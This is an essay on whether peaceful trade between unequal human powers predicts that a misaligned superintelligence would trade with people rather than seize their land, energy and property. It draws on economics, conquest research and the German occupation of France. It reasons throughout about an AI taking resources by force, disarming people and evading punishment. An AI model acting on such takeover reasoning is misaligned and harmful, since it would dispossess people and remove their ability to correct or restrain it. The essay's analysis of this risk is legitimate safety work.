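# Are power differences between humans in history a good guide to the risk from advanced AI?

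## The argument that the strong will trade with the weak

Researchers disagree about how a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every task, including strategy, would treat humans. Much of the worry concerns misaligned AI, a system whose goals give little or no weight to what people want. Such a system would not need to hate people to take what they own. Land, energy and equipment help with almost any goal, and people own nearly all of them at present. A system that could take them at little risk would have no obvious reason to pay for them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, calls the expectation of catastrophe the conventional wisdom but thinks it goes too far.

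One argument against expecting a superintelligence to destroy humanity is that large power differences among humans do not usually end in destruction. The United States could defeat most of the countries it trades with, but it still buys from them. Wealthy people hire people who own almost nothing. If the stronger side normally prefers a deal with the weaker side, a superintelligence might too. Critics reply that peace between unequal humans depends on conditions that AI could change, above all the value of human work.

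### Jones's claim, step by step

Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, made the point on Twitter. According to the forum post *AGI & War*, a few of Jones's tweets implied that the very wide power differences of today are evidence that superintelligence will not lead to doom, the usual shorthand for human extinction or something close to it. The post also fills in the reasoning. Powerful parties today find it better to trade with the powerless than to destroy them and take what they have, because trade is so beneficial and war so costly, and it is hard to see why a still more powerful party would judge differently. Written out in steps, with the subject of each one marked, the argument runs:

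1. (History) Countries and people of very unequal power live side by side today.
2. (History) The stronger side mostly trades with the weaker side, and seldom destroys it or takes everything it has.
3. (History) The stronger side behaves this way out of self-interest, since trade brings large gains and war is costly.
4. (AI) A superintelligence would also weigh the gains from trade against the gains from force.
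5. (AI) The comparison would come out the same way, even though the gap in power would be much wider.
6. (AI, the conclusion) A superintelligence would therefore trade with people and would not destroy them.

A large part of the argument's appeal to economists is that it doesn't require the strong to be kind. A misaligned AI that cared nothing for people could still find it worthwhile to trade with them, just as an importer can trade with a supplier without caring about them. The argument is also compatible with many wars, because it is about what stronger parties usually do.

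*AGI & War* calls the argument reasonable and accepts its account of the present, but disputes that the comparison would also favor trade for a superintelligence. It argues that after AGI (AI that can do nearly all the work people can do), human work becomes cheap and most value lies in property, which is easier to steal than people are to control.

The self-interest explanation may also be wrong, or at least incomplete. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, another forum post, gives a longer list of reasons why one rich country does not invade another. Much of the target's value lies in its population and infrastructure, which an invader would need time and effort to win over or rebuild. The invader would also suffer damage. Governments are risk averse and rarely plan far ahead, and their elites and voters might refuse to go along. Some of these reasons, such as damage in war, could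 apply to an AI system, but others, such as the difficulty of persuading voters, seem specific to human states.

### When a past case supports a prediction

In an argument from analogy, we infer that one case has a feature because a similar case has it. The two cases must be alike in whatever produces that feature. A doctor who knows that a drug is safe for adults cannot infer that it is safe for infants just because both have livers. The doctor would also need to know that infants' livers break the drug down in the same way.

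The obvious similarity in Jones's analogy is a large gap in power. But such a gap does not produce peace, and if anything it makes conquest easier. The peace must therefore come from another feature of the relationship, and the analogy is only as good as the chance that this feature will also be present between people and a superintelligence.

*AGI & War* presents the claim in terms of evidence. An observation favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that the first made it more likely. If strong countries trade with weak ones because they want what the people there produce, an optimist and a pessimist about superintelligence would both have predicted today's trade, so it shouldn't change either's view much. But if strong countries hold back from attacking for a reason that would restrain any powerful agent, such as the waste of fighting, the same trade does favour the optimist's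 view.

A list of examples doesn't show how often the strong conquer the weak. Suppose there are 200 pairs of neighbours, one side far stronger in each, and the stronger side has conquered the weaker in 40. A pessimist could list the 40 conquests, and an optimist could list the 160 peaceful pairs. Both lists would be accurate, but someone who read only one of them couldn't tell that the rate of conquest was one in five. If the optimist's list uses present-day examples of trade, it is also biased, because it leaves out the peoples whom stronger neighbours have already destroyed or absorbed.

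*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* also argues that stories are good for conveying a risk but bad for predicting the future, since most are too specific to be probable and rely on short, simple chains of causes. Forecasters often prefer to begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the outcome occurred. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the risk from superhuman AGI. Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier attempt and attributed this largely to superhuman AGI being in a real sense unprecedented. This is a serious difficulty, because neighbouring states today and first contacts between distant societies would probably give quite different rates of conquest, and a forecaster cannot determine by counting cases which of the two a superintelligence resembles.

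### History on both sides

Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution* observes that commentators entranced by AI and those alarmed by it have both turned to history. On the alarmed side, James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with cases where a similar pattern has already done serious harm. Miller, an economics professor at Smith College, wrote the essay with extensive help from AI.

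Several of its cases concern small forces with an advantage in weapons or organisation. Portugal, a small, relatively poor kingdom, used better ships, cannon and navigation to extract monopolies and concessions from much larger states on the coasts of Africa and Asia. A few thousand Normans and their allies won at Hastings in 1066, and Norman rulers then rebuilt English landholding, law and church offices around their own networks. Other cases concern hired or purchased soldiers. The Ayyubid sultans of Egypt bought boys from the steppe and trained them as the ruler's own cavalry. When a sultan died during a war, the officers of that cavalry held the main army, the forts and the treasury, and within a few years they had replaced the dynasty.

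The British East India Company is the case that bears most directly on Jones's claim. It began as a trading firm, acquired an army and the right to collect taxes, and ended up ruling large parts of India. Someone who looked only at its early decades would have concluded that it preferred to trade. But a party that trades at first can still turn to conquest once the balance of power has shifted.

However, Miller chose these cases for how they ended. He did not count the mercenary armies that served out their contracts and went home, or the small states whose strong neighbours left them alone. In a later comment, Miller agreed that including "successful defenses" would have made the article stronger. The list also includes rabbits in Australia, cancer cells, and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI within five days of the board's decision to remove him, which have little in common with superintelligence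 beyond the pattern they illustrate. The cases refute the claim that stronger parties always find trade the better bargain, but they don't show how often stronger parties do.

Thompson, who is on the optimistic side, also begins with predation, citing Viking raids on coastal Europe, feudal lords who took tribute from serfs, and governments that took from their subjects and neighbours. Thompson accepts this record and asks what incentives lay behind it. Much of the disagreement between the camps is about why such things happened rather than what happened, and the economics of trade and force is more useful for answering that question than another list of examples.

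### Comparative advantage

Economists who expect people and AI to trade often begin with comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would, even if it is worse at making everything. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, which credits David Ricardo with first formalising the idea, gives the example of a master weaver who is better than the apprentice at every task. The master still leaves the apprentice to wind the bobbins, because winding them would take time away from weaving.

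Suppose that in an hour the stronger side can make 10 tools or 20 units of food, and the weaker side can make 1 tool or 4 units of food. The stronger side is ten times better at making tools and five times better at producing food. But to make a tool, the stronger side gives up 2 units of food, while the weaker side gives up 4. Both are therefore better off if the stronger side trades tools for food at any rate between 2 and 4 units per tool. At a rate of 3, if each side works for an hour and they trade one tool, the stronger side ends up with 21 units of food instead of 20, and the weaker side ends up with a tool and 1 unit of food instead of just a tool.

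| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side | 9 tools, 2 food | 9 tools, 3 food |
| Weaker side | 1 tool, 0 food | 1 tool, 1 food |

Without trade, the stronger side spends 54 minutes making its 9 tools and the last 6 minutes growing food. With trade, it makes 10 tools and trades one for 3 units of food. The weaker side grows 4 units of food, trades 3 for the tool and keeps one. Without trade, it would have spent the whole hour making the tool. Trade therefore leaves each side with one more unit of food.

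This result holds however large the gap in skill is. If the stronger side's output of both goods rose a thousandfold, it would still give up 2 units of food to make each tool, so the same swap would still help both sides. This is why the theorem appeals to people thinking about superintelligence. But the gain would become trivial to the stronger side. The swap gains it one unit of food, and it could grow 20 units in an hour before the increase and 20,000 after it.

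### What the theorem leaves out

Simon Lermen objects in *Comparative advantage and AI* that if comparative advantage were enough to keep a weaker side safe, it would have protected every weaker side in history, and people would trade with ants. He was responding to a website on which Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, illustrated comparative advantage between people and AI. A commenter protested that Krier had been writing about AGI, not superintelligence. The theorem of comparative advantage is correct in both settings, but it shows how two parties should divide tasks to maximize their total output. The weaker side's survival depends on other things.

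First, the weaker side may not earn enough from trade to live on. In the example above, it can earn at most 4 units of food an hour, or tools of that value. A worker who needs 5 units for every hour worked will starve, even though trading earns more than working alone. The calculation leaves out the subsistence wage, which is the minimum a worker needs to stay alive. *Why I'm worried about job loss* likewise argues that comparative advantage implies that some human labour will remain valuable in some configuration, but does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

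The example also assumed that the weaker side keeps its fields. Suppose the stronger side could grow 20 units an hour on the field where the weaker side grows 4. Trade brings the stronger side about one unit for each hour the weaker side works, while taking the field would bring it 20 units for each hour of its own labour, if it had labour to spare. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about superintelligence, makes a similar argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Comparative advantage does not imply that Earth can use $77 of sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if Earth could.

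The proviso about spare labour matters a good deal in human cases, because workers sent to the new field have to leave their old jobs. It would matter much less to an AI that could do the same work and run as many copies of itself as its hardware allowed. One participant in the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless* argued that the AI would then gain more by using the inputs that sustain people to produce more AI labour. This conclusion holds only if AI is a near-perfect substitute for people, which another participant called a very big "if".

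The argument's most important omission is robbery. The theorem of comparative advantage compares trading with staying apart. A commenter on Lermen's post noted that it assumes both traders can choose to stay apart, and that it does not rule out one of them doing even better by killing the other and taking the goods. In economics, a party's outside option is the best it can do if it refuses a deal. In the example, the weaker side's outside option is one tool an hour, but only while the stronger side lets it keep its time and what it makes.

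In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades one video for two hamburgers, the AI spends 10 joules to get a video it would have spent 20 joules making, so it saves 10. If it instead took the 10,000 joules the person would have used, it could make 500 videos. For a person who makes a hundred videos a day and an AI that plans only for that day, the paper estimates that the AI would attempt the theft even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. That threshold is too low if the AI loses the day's trade by making the attempt. A hundred swaps would save it 1,000 joules and a successful theft would bring it a million, so it would need at least a one in a thousand chance. Even with that correction, the gains from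 trade would give very little protection to a weaker side with no other defence.

### The seize-or-trade test

Any prediction about what a stronger side will do has to put force and trade into the same sum. The seize-or-trade test does this by setting what the stronger side gains by force, after costs, against what it gains by trade. Force pays when

R + eL − C > T

Here R is the value of the property the stronger side can take, such as land, ore, machines or gold. L is the value of the weaker side's work, and e is the share of that value the stronger side could obtain by force, for example through slavery or taxes under occupation. C is the cost of winning and then keeping control, including any punishment by third parties. T is the stronger side's gain from trade. All the amounts must cover the same period, because a war costs most at the start, while an occupation may make or lose money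 for decades.

A separate e is needed because people can resist in ways that property cannot. They work slowly, hide part of the harvest, break tools and run away, and the guards who might stop them need wages. *AGI & War* bases its account of the present on this difficulty. It argues that most of the value of production goes to people, who are hard to control, so a conqueror would destroy much of what it came for. The post's example is the United States and Mexico, where Mexico's property alone would not be worth the trouble of a conquest.

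As an example with invented figures, let R be 20, L 80, e 0.3, C 40 and T 30. Force yields property worth 20, plus 0.3 × 80 = 24 from people's work, minus the cost of 40, for a net gain of 4. Trade yields 30, so the stronger side would trade even if it were certain to win the war.

With the other figures held fixed, force would be more profitable than trade if the share of work it could capture rose from 30 per cent to more than 62.5 per cent, if the property were worth more than 46, or if the cost of winning and holding fell below 14. In real cases the figures would change together. For instance, the gain from trade depends partly on the value of the weaker side's work, because people whose work is worth little have little to sell except their property.

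The test simplifies in other ways too. A stronger side may hold back out of conscience when force would benefit it, or attack out of hatred or fear when force would not. It may also combine force and trade by imposing a sale on terms that no free seller would accept. And T counts only the stronger side's gain, so the weaker side may not do well even when the test favours trade.

Thompson treats the same choice as a game, in which the cost of force depends on how the weaker side responds. A misaligned superintelligence wants zinc that people own, and it can buy the zinc at the market price or steal it. If it steals, people can either accept the loss or pay to recover the zinc and punish the theft, for example with fines or caps on electricity and computing power. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft, so it trades if it expects punishment. People will punish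 only if doing so hurts them less than accepting the loss. An AI that can work this out will ignore any threat that would hurt people more to carry out than the theft did, so such a threat adds nothing to C.

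## Trade between unequal countries and people today

The United States spent $954 billion on its armed forces in 2025 and Mexico spent $13.6 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). The two countries trade heavily despite this gap of 70 to 1. FreightWaves' *US-Mexico trade hits new high of $872B in 2025* reports that their two-way trade that year was the largest the United States has ever recorded with any country. With services included, USAFacts puts American imports from Mexico at $585 billion and exports at $391 billion, a total slightly larger than the US military budget. Carbajal (2026), in *Trade Between Mexico and the US Reaches Record of $404 Billion*, reported that trade from January to May 2026 was 13 per cent higher than in the same months of 2025.

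These totals overstate what the United States would lose if the trade stopped. In the seize-or-trade test, T is the gain from trade, which is usually much smaller than the value of the goods traded. If American buyers could get the same imports elsewhere for 10% more, they would pay about $58 billion more a year without Mexico as a supplier. Any losses to American exporters would add to that.

The United States invaded Mexico in 1846, and Mexico gave up about half of its territory in the treaty that ended the war. The gap in power is wider now, but there has been no second conquest. This supports Jones's argument, because it shows that a wider gap need not bring more conquest. But it also means that the present peace depends on something that changed after the 1840s and could change again.

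Force also remains part of the relationship. El Imparcial's *Claudia Sheinbaum confirma que Donald Trump ha presionado varias veces* (2026) reports that Trump has asked several times for American forces to join operations against drug cartels inside Mexico. Sheinbaum, Mexico's president, refused and offered security cooperation without foreign agents on Mexican soil. Such operations would fall far short of conquest, but they concern something the United States wants and cannot simply buy.

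Optimists also point to countries that have no army and suffer no invasion. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948, and Iceland has no standing army. But both have allies, Costa Rica through a defence treaty among American states and Iceland through NATO. An attacker would have to count the allies' response as part of C, the cost of force. In May 1940, when Iceland was neutral and had no such allies, Britain landed troops there over its government's protests to keep Germany from using the island.

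### Yudkowsky's 77 dollars

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* responds to a different argument for optimism. Some supporters of faster AI development claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky considers what a superintelligence would give up by doing so. In his example, it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and has to leave a gap so that sunlight still reaches Earth.

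At Earth's distance, the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is about 150 billion metres. Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is about 6.4 million metres. Earth's share of the light is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, had a fortune of about $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it.

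Yudkowsky says the analogy is narrow and shows only that a low cost is no reason to pay for something one does not want. It does not deny that Arnault has done good in the world. Even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible gifts than that. Yudkowsky adds that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity could live on 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. A superintelligence that wanted people to survive would therefore not need a large solar system to keep them alive.

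A superintelligence would give up so small a share of the solar system's resources by sparing Earth that it might do so out of very slight concern for people. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made a similar argument. One objection is that an AI with slight, odd preferences about people might want something much worse for them than survival. In either case, the outcome depends on what the AI wants, as Yudkowsky argues, and the size of the solar system matters only because it reduces the share of resources the AI would give up.

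The essay then compares people trying to buy the sunlight to someone trying to sell Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. He might even value the cookie at more than $77, but he would still refuse because he can get one for much less elsewhere. A superintelligence would likewise refuse to give up sunlight for goods that it could make itself with fewer resources.

### Barnett's reply

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, replied that workers regularly earn far more than $77 by trading with billionaires, because they have more to sell than a cookie. He argued that Yudkowsky had not shown that people would have nothing of substantial value to sell to AIs. Barnett also pointed to countries with little or no military that their neighbours leave alone. He prefers what he calls the standard explanation in social science, that countries usually, though not always, lose more by going to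 war than by compromising. Generosity is another possible explanation.

Suppose two sides dispute property worth 100, the stronger side has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger side can expect 90 − 10 = 80 from war, and the weaker side 10 − 10 = 0. Both would do better with any settlement that gives the stronger side between 80 and 100. Because war destroys value, some deal is always better for both sides, provided that both know the odds and will keep their word.

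But such a deal can be very bad for the weaker side. If the stronger side's chance of winning rises to 99 per cent and each side's loss from fighting falls to 1, the stronger side can expect 98 from war, so it will accept no settlement that leaves the weaker side with more than 2. Even if Barnett is right that compromise is better than war, people could lose nearly everything they own in the compromise.

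One commenter objected that, as far as they could remember, only 8 per cent of the last 3,500 years had been entirely free of war. Barnett answered that people could still usually get what they want peacefully. Both can be true. If there were 200 pairs of neighbours and each pair independently went to war in one year out of eighty, only about 8 per cent of years would be free of war, even though each pair would be at peace almost 99 per cent of the time.

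Barnett thinks law plays a large part in keeping the peace. He describes a man who cares only about himself but obeys the law because, if he broke it, he would lose trading partners and allies and might go to prison. A misaligned AI could have similar reasons to obey, and it could grow rich under existing laws without overthrowing anyone, so misalignment alone does not imply that an AI will steal.

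However, the selfish man obeys the law because courts and police are stronger than he is, and the same is true of the billionaire. If the billionaire robbed his employees, the state could easily defeat him, so he is not really the stronger side in a fight. His dealings with workers show how rich people behave when a government can punish them, but they are weak evidence of how someone nobody could punish would behave. Barnett expects superintelligences to be restrained by AIs enforcing the law on one another, rather than by human courts, under legal systems descended from today's. People would then be safe only if the enforcing AIs had reasons to protect them too.

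### The decline of conquest since 1945

No world government polices the United States, so its peace with Mexico is better evidence for Jones's argument than the billionaire's peace with his workers. The peace with Mexico is also part of a wider pattern, since the conquest of entire states almost stopped after 1945. *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* describes earlier conquests, such as those of Korea in 1905 and Estonia in 1940, and of Poland, which stronger neighbours partitioned several times.

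In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal attributes the drop to norms. Governments came to treat taking another country's territory as illegitimate, and the United Nations Charter forbids the use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. The United States did much to promote this norm, but *The Return of Conquest?* notes that Woodrow Wilson could defend territorial integrity more easily because his country had already finished its own conquests, including the capture of Native American lands. If strong countries adopt a rule once they have the land they want, that is weak evidence that they would accept it while they still wanted more.

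The norm has also protected borders better than governments. Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States overthrew their governments without seeking territory. If people lost control of their governments to a superintelligence, that could be a disaster even if no borders changed.

Other political scientists doubt that the norm had much effect. Mark Zacher, whose work helped establish the idea of a territorial integrity norm, counted forty attempts to take territory after the Second World War, though relatively few succeeded. Using newer and fuller data, Altman found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then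 tried to occupy large areas, whereas now they more often seize a small area quickly and try to avoid a war over it.

States that seize territory have increasingly picked areas with few people and no garrison, where a seizure is less likely to start a war. Altman concludes that states are avoiding war rather than respecting borders, and that most of the evidence for the effect of the norm against conquest does not hold up with the new data. If Altman is right, the weaker side's safety depends largely on its ability to harm an attacker. A superintelligence that could take what it wanted without provoking a damaging response would have little reason to hold back.

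However, Altman and Lee (2022) found in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the material or ethnic value of disputed land does little to explain why states seize it. They trace many attempts to officers seeking to advance their careers, and argue that those who seize territory often do it to be seen doing it. An AI system might have no such motive, so at least one human cause of aggression may not apply to it.

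Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several writers have warned that conquest is returning. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) says the norm against conquest is crumbling, and warns that other powers may be tempted to start wars of conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially with international recognition. It also calls the invasion an outlier, because Russia tried to capture an entire country. One such attempt cannot show that conquest is as common as it used to be.

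Governments are spending as if the danger of attack has grown. According to SIPRI, world military spending rose for the eleventh year in a row in 2025, to $2,887 billion, 41 per cent more than in 2016. Ukraine spent an estimated 40 per cent of its national income on defence. Guyana, a small country with oil in a region that Venezuela claims, raised its military budget by 16 per cent to $248 million. These budgets reflect fear of attack and preparation for it, so they are only indirect evidence about how often attacks will come.

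### Trade links, weapons and democracy

Trade itself may keep the peace, since a country that attacks a trading partner loses the trade. Barnett thinks easier long-distance trade and communication are a large part of why the modern world is fairly peaceful, and he expects both to last. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) reviews several criticisms of the idea that trade brings peace. One is that if a country has so much trade to lose that it becomes cautious about war, its enemy may press harder, so the overall effect on the chance of war could go either way. Another is that trade policy may matter more than the amount of trade.

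A further difficulty in the case of AI is that cheap transport helps only people who have something to sell. Trade could restrain a superintelligence for as long as people supplied things that it could not get by itself with fewer resources, which is the Oreo condition again.

Nuclear weapons and alliances make it more dangerous to attack the countries they protect. They may explain why the largest powers have not fought one another directly on a large scale since 1945, but they do not explain why the United States leaves Mexico unconquered. Mexico has no nuclear weapons, and no ally could defend it against an American invasion. Deterrence could also work on an AI, since a system that runs in data centres needs electricity, chips and cooling, which people could destroy. It would stop working once the AI could disarm people before they attacked, or rebuild faster than they could do damage.

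Democracies also rarely fight one another, perhaps because voters have to fight and pay for wars and elected governments are used to settling disputes by bargaining. This explanation fits the United States and Mexico today, but it is the one least likely to apply to a misaligned AI, which would have no voters to answer to.

### Why the price of labour matters

Critics of Jones's argument rely most on the remaining explanation, which is that peace depends on an economy in which skilled labour is expensive and resources are relatively cheap. A commenter made this argument in the discussion with Barnett, adding that AI would reverse these conditions by making labour cheap and leaving resources scarce. Barnett asked why expensive labour should make the world peaceful. He did not find the argument compelling without a more explicit theory of the present peace and of how its causes would change.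 He added that if factories and machines became the expensive part of the economy, a counter-attack on them would be very costly, which would be a strong reason to avoid war.

His demand is fair, but research on the decline of conquest meets much of it. In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) ask why powerful countries no longer conquer even states whose wealth is easy to extract. They attribute this to the conqueror's own productivity, which affects the profits of conquest in opposing ways. One effect of higher productivity is a higher opportunity cost, which is what the conqueror gives up by using its resources for conquest instead of something else.

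Suppose an oilfield yields $10 billion a year and it takes 100,000 soldiers, guards and officials to hold it. In a poor country, where each of them would otherwise produce $20,000 a year, the occupation costs $2 billion in lost production and leaves a profit of $8 billion. In a rich country, where each would produce $120,000, the occupation costs $12 billion and loses $2 billion. The rich country is far better able to take the field, but has less reason to. But if better equipment let the rich country hold the field with 50,000 people, the occupation would cost $6 billion and be profitable again. Growth therefore discourages conquest only if the cost of each occupier rises faster than the number needed falls.

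If AI-run machines could replace each occupier for $5,000 a year, holding the field with 100,000 machines would cost $0.5 billion and leave a profit of $9.5 billion. The stronger side would have the rich country's weapons without taking highly productive people away from other work.

Cheap labour would also change the rest of the seize-or-trade test. At present, trade is usually a better way than force to benefit from other people's work, though how much an occupier can extract from a productive population is disputed. If AI could do the same work for less, the stronger side would gain less from trade, while the oil and land would still be worth taking. Cheaper labour would therefore favour force both by lowering its cost and by reducing the gain from trade.

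Barnett's point about factories is still a good one, because the oilfield example leaves out the damage a war would do. If the weaker side could destroy $10 billion of the stronger side's machinery each year, seizing the oilfield would be unprofitable even with cheap machine soldiers. But this protection works only if the weaker side can strike back or other powerful parties are willing to do so on its behalf. Expensive labour protects even countries with neither defence, because it makes them unprofitable to occupy.

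The labour theory fits the broad timing, since conquest was common for centuries when workers were poor and declined as they became more productive, but most rival theories fit it too. Nuclear weapons, the United Nations Charter, wider alliances, the spread of democracy and a great expansion of trade all arrived within a few decades of one another, so we cannot tell from the peace since 1945 alone how much each contributed. Someone who thinks law or trade was the main cause of the peace can reasonably be more hopeful about AI than someone who credits the price of labour.

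## The German occupation of Europe, 1940 to 1945

Optimists and pessimists about superintelligence often both assume that conquering a modern economy is unprofitable because its people are too hard to control. In the seize-or-trade test, this means that e, the share of the value of people's work that a conqueror can get by force, is small. Germany's occupation of Europe in the Second World War is a good way to check this assumption, because Germany captured several rich industrial countries and took much of what it wanted through their central banks, which kept records.

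### Liberman's argument that conquest can pay

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, the political scientist Peter Liberman (1996) found that occupiers who were ruthless enough could suppress resistance and profit from conquest. This challenged what he calls the quagmire view, that strikes, sabotage and foot-dragging by a nationalistic population will wipe out a conqueror's profits. He examined the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923 and 1924, Japan's empire from 1910 to 1945, the German occupation of Western Europe from 1940 to 1944, and Soviet rule over Eastern Europe until 1989.

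Liberman measures success by cumulativity, the degree to which a conqueror can add a captured economy to its own. Cumulativity is the rate at which the conqueror extracts resources from the captured country, divided by the rate at which it mobilises resources at home. If a government devotes 60 per cent of its output at home to a war and extracts 30 per cent of the captured country's output, cumulativity is 50 per cent. The captured country is then worth half as much as an equally rich ally that mobilises at the same rate as the conqueror. Liberman considers one half a conservative estimate of a captured country's worth.

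He also found that industrial societies were easier to coerce than poor ones, the reverse of what the quagmire view predicts. They had more to take, and the occupier had more ways to apply pressure. A peasant family can hide grain and live on it, but a steelworker needs wages, a ration card and a mill supplied with coal, which an occupier can cut off. People who depend so heavily on supplies from elsewhere have a strong motive to collaborate. In France, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, Germany commandeered 92 per cent of the oil and cut off 40 per cent of the coal.

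Conquest was not always profitable. Liberman attributes its failures in Belgium during the First World War and in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation to a lack of ruthlessness. Conquerors also did badly when the captured territory was too poor, when they cared more about strategic aims than revenue, or when they did not hold the territory long enough for investment in it to pay off.

### How France paid for its own occupation

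At the armistice of 1940, Germany demanded 400 million francs a day in "occupation costs", far more than it spent on the occupation. The Banque de France, France's central bank, created the money and credited it to a German account, which German agencies used to buy weapons, trucks and food from French suppliers. A manufacturer who sold them a truck received ordinary francs that could pay wages and buy steel, so the firm had a business reason to fill the order. The rest of the population bore the loss, because the country now had more money and fewer goods.

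The French government at Vichy, which collaborated with Germany, tried to contain the resulting inflation. It raised taxes, froze wages, controlled prices and pressed banks to buy government bonds. White calculates in *The Long Shadow of Vichy* that taxes covered 30 per cent of the transfer, borrowing 36 per cent and newly created money 34 per cent. The French finance inspector Pierre Arnoult later said that the Germans always paid properly, but with money they had stolen from the French.

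This method made extraction cheap for Germany. Looters have to find goods, guard them and carry them away, and they can take a machine only once. In France, the tax offices, banks and firms did the collecting, and the factories kept producing. In *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006) note that French leaders saw collaboration as a lesser evil than violent seizure, and that collaboration kept Germany's costs of extraction low. Until the threat of an Allied landing grew in 1943, Germany needed fewer than 40,000 officers, many of them unfit or over age, to administer a country of about 40 million people. In *Paying for Hitler's War*, Scherner and White describe the same kind of account at the central banks of Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway. In Eastern Europe, the Germans created new central banks to use the method there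 too.

The small number of administrators also weakens one explanation for the decline of conquest. Coe and Markowitz argue that rich countries avoid conquest partly because their own people are too productive to spare as occupiers. But if the occupied country's officials do most of the administrative work, the conqueror can spare the few people it needs to send.

The payments were very large:

| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
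|---|---|---|
| 1940 (from June) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (until liberation) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

These shares are somewhat too high, because official GDP leaves out the black market. If the black market added a fifth to output, the share in 1943 would be about 46 per cent. But the table also leaves out the looting of 1940. After adjusting for inflation, White puts the payments at 111 per cent of France's GDP in 1939, or 147 per cent including the looted goods. The indemnity Germany imposed on France in 1871 was about 25 per cent of a year's GDP. The reparations imposed on Germany after the First World War were 83 per cent, and Germany defaulted on them.

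Living standards in France fell sharply. The official adult ration dropped from 2,500 calories a day in 1939 to a low of 1,200, and by the end of the war the meat ration was 18 per cent of what people had eaten before. Occhino and colleagues used a model of the French economy to estimate that the total burden of the occupation was equivalent to losing about 20 per cent of consumption every year for twenty years. The payments alone accounted for 16 per cent. In the published version, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?*, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2008) call their estimates lower bounds because the model assumes that the economy worked smoothly apart from the wartime policies.

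Germany also took workers. In the autumn of 1943, it held 739,000 French prisoners of war and 649,000 French civilian workers, together about a tenth of France's labour force. Many of the civilians were conscripts. Taking workers was a less efficient way to exploit the French than buying their goods, because many young people fled conscription and joined the Resistance, and a worker sent to Germany could no longer produce anything in France. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, eventually exempted workers in selected French factories from the draft.

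German demands also shrank the French economy that had to meet them. According to official figures, French output fell by at least a quarter between 1938 and 1943, though the black market made up part of the loss. The Wilson Quarterly reports that the economists concluded the payments were probably about the most a conqueror can extract while leaving a state intact. Even so, wartime France seems to contradict the assumption that a modern population is too hard to control. Across Europe, according to Scherner and White, money from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs.

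### How far the result generalises

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, objects that Liberman could study only countries that someone had managed to conquer. A population that fights hard is difficult to defeat and would probably also be difficult to hold, so the sample leaves out the places where occupation would have yielded least. Brooks suspects that Germany would have met much more resistance in Britain than it did in France. A superintelligence strong enough to defeat anyone would not have to restrict itself to easy targets, so estimates based on France may overstate what it could extract by the same methods.

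Brooks also doubts that the Soviet Union profited from Eastern Europe. As late as 1988, a report to the Soviet premier put the subsidy to its allies there at $17 billion a year. Liberman replies that the allies' armies were worth more than the subsidies, but it is unclear how loyally those armies would have fought. Soviet control of Eastern Europe is Liberman's only case from after 1945, so his evidence that conquest is still profitable is much weaker than his evidence that it used to be.

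Economies have changed since then as well. Brooks argues that advanced countries are now less rewarding to conquer, partly because firms spread production over several countries and partly because more of the value lies in knowledge. A conqueror who captures one link in a supply chain doesn't get the rest of it, and engineers can withhold ideas more easily than miners can withhold coal. Withholding ideas would protect people much less from an AI that didn't need their engineers. Dispersed production might still be an obstacle, unless the AI could seize the whole supply chain or rebuild the missing parts.

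Liberman's accounts also leave out the cost of winning the war and any retaliation by other states. In the seize-or-trade test, he measures what a conqueror can extract and the part of C that comes from keeping control, but omits most of the rest. In a review of the book for Times Higher Education, *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), Alex Danchev calls this definition of profit too narrow, because outside coalitions defeated both Germany and Japan. Liberman accepts that such costs make most expansion unprofitable. But he thinks that if the Allies had not intervened and the German army had remained loyal and brutal, occupied Europe might still be working for the Nazis.

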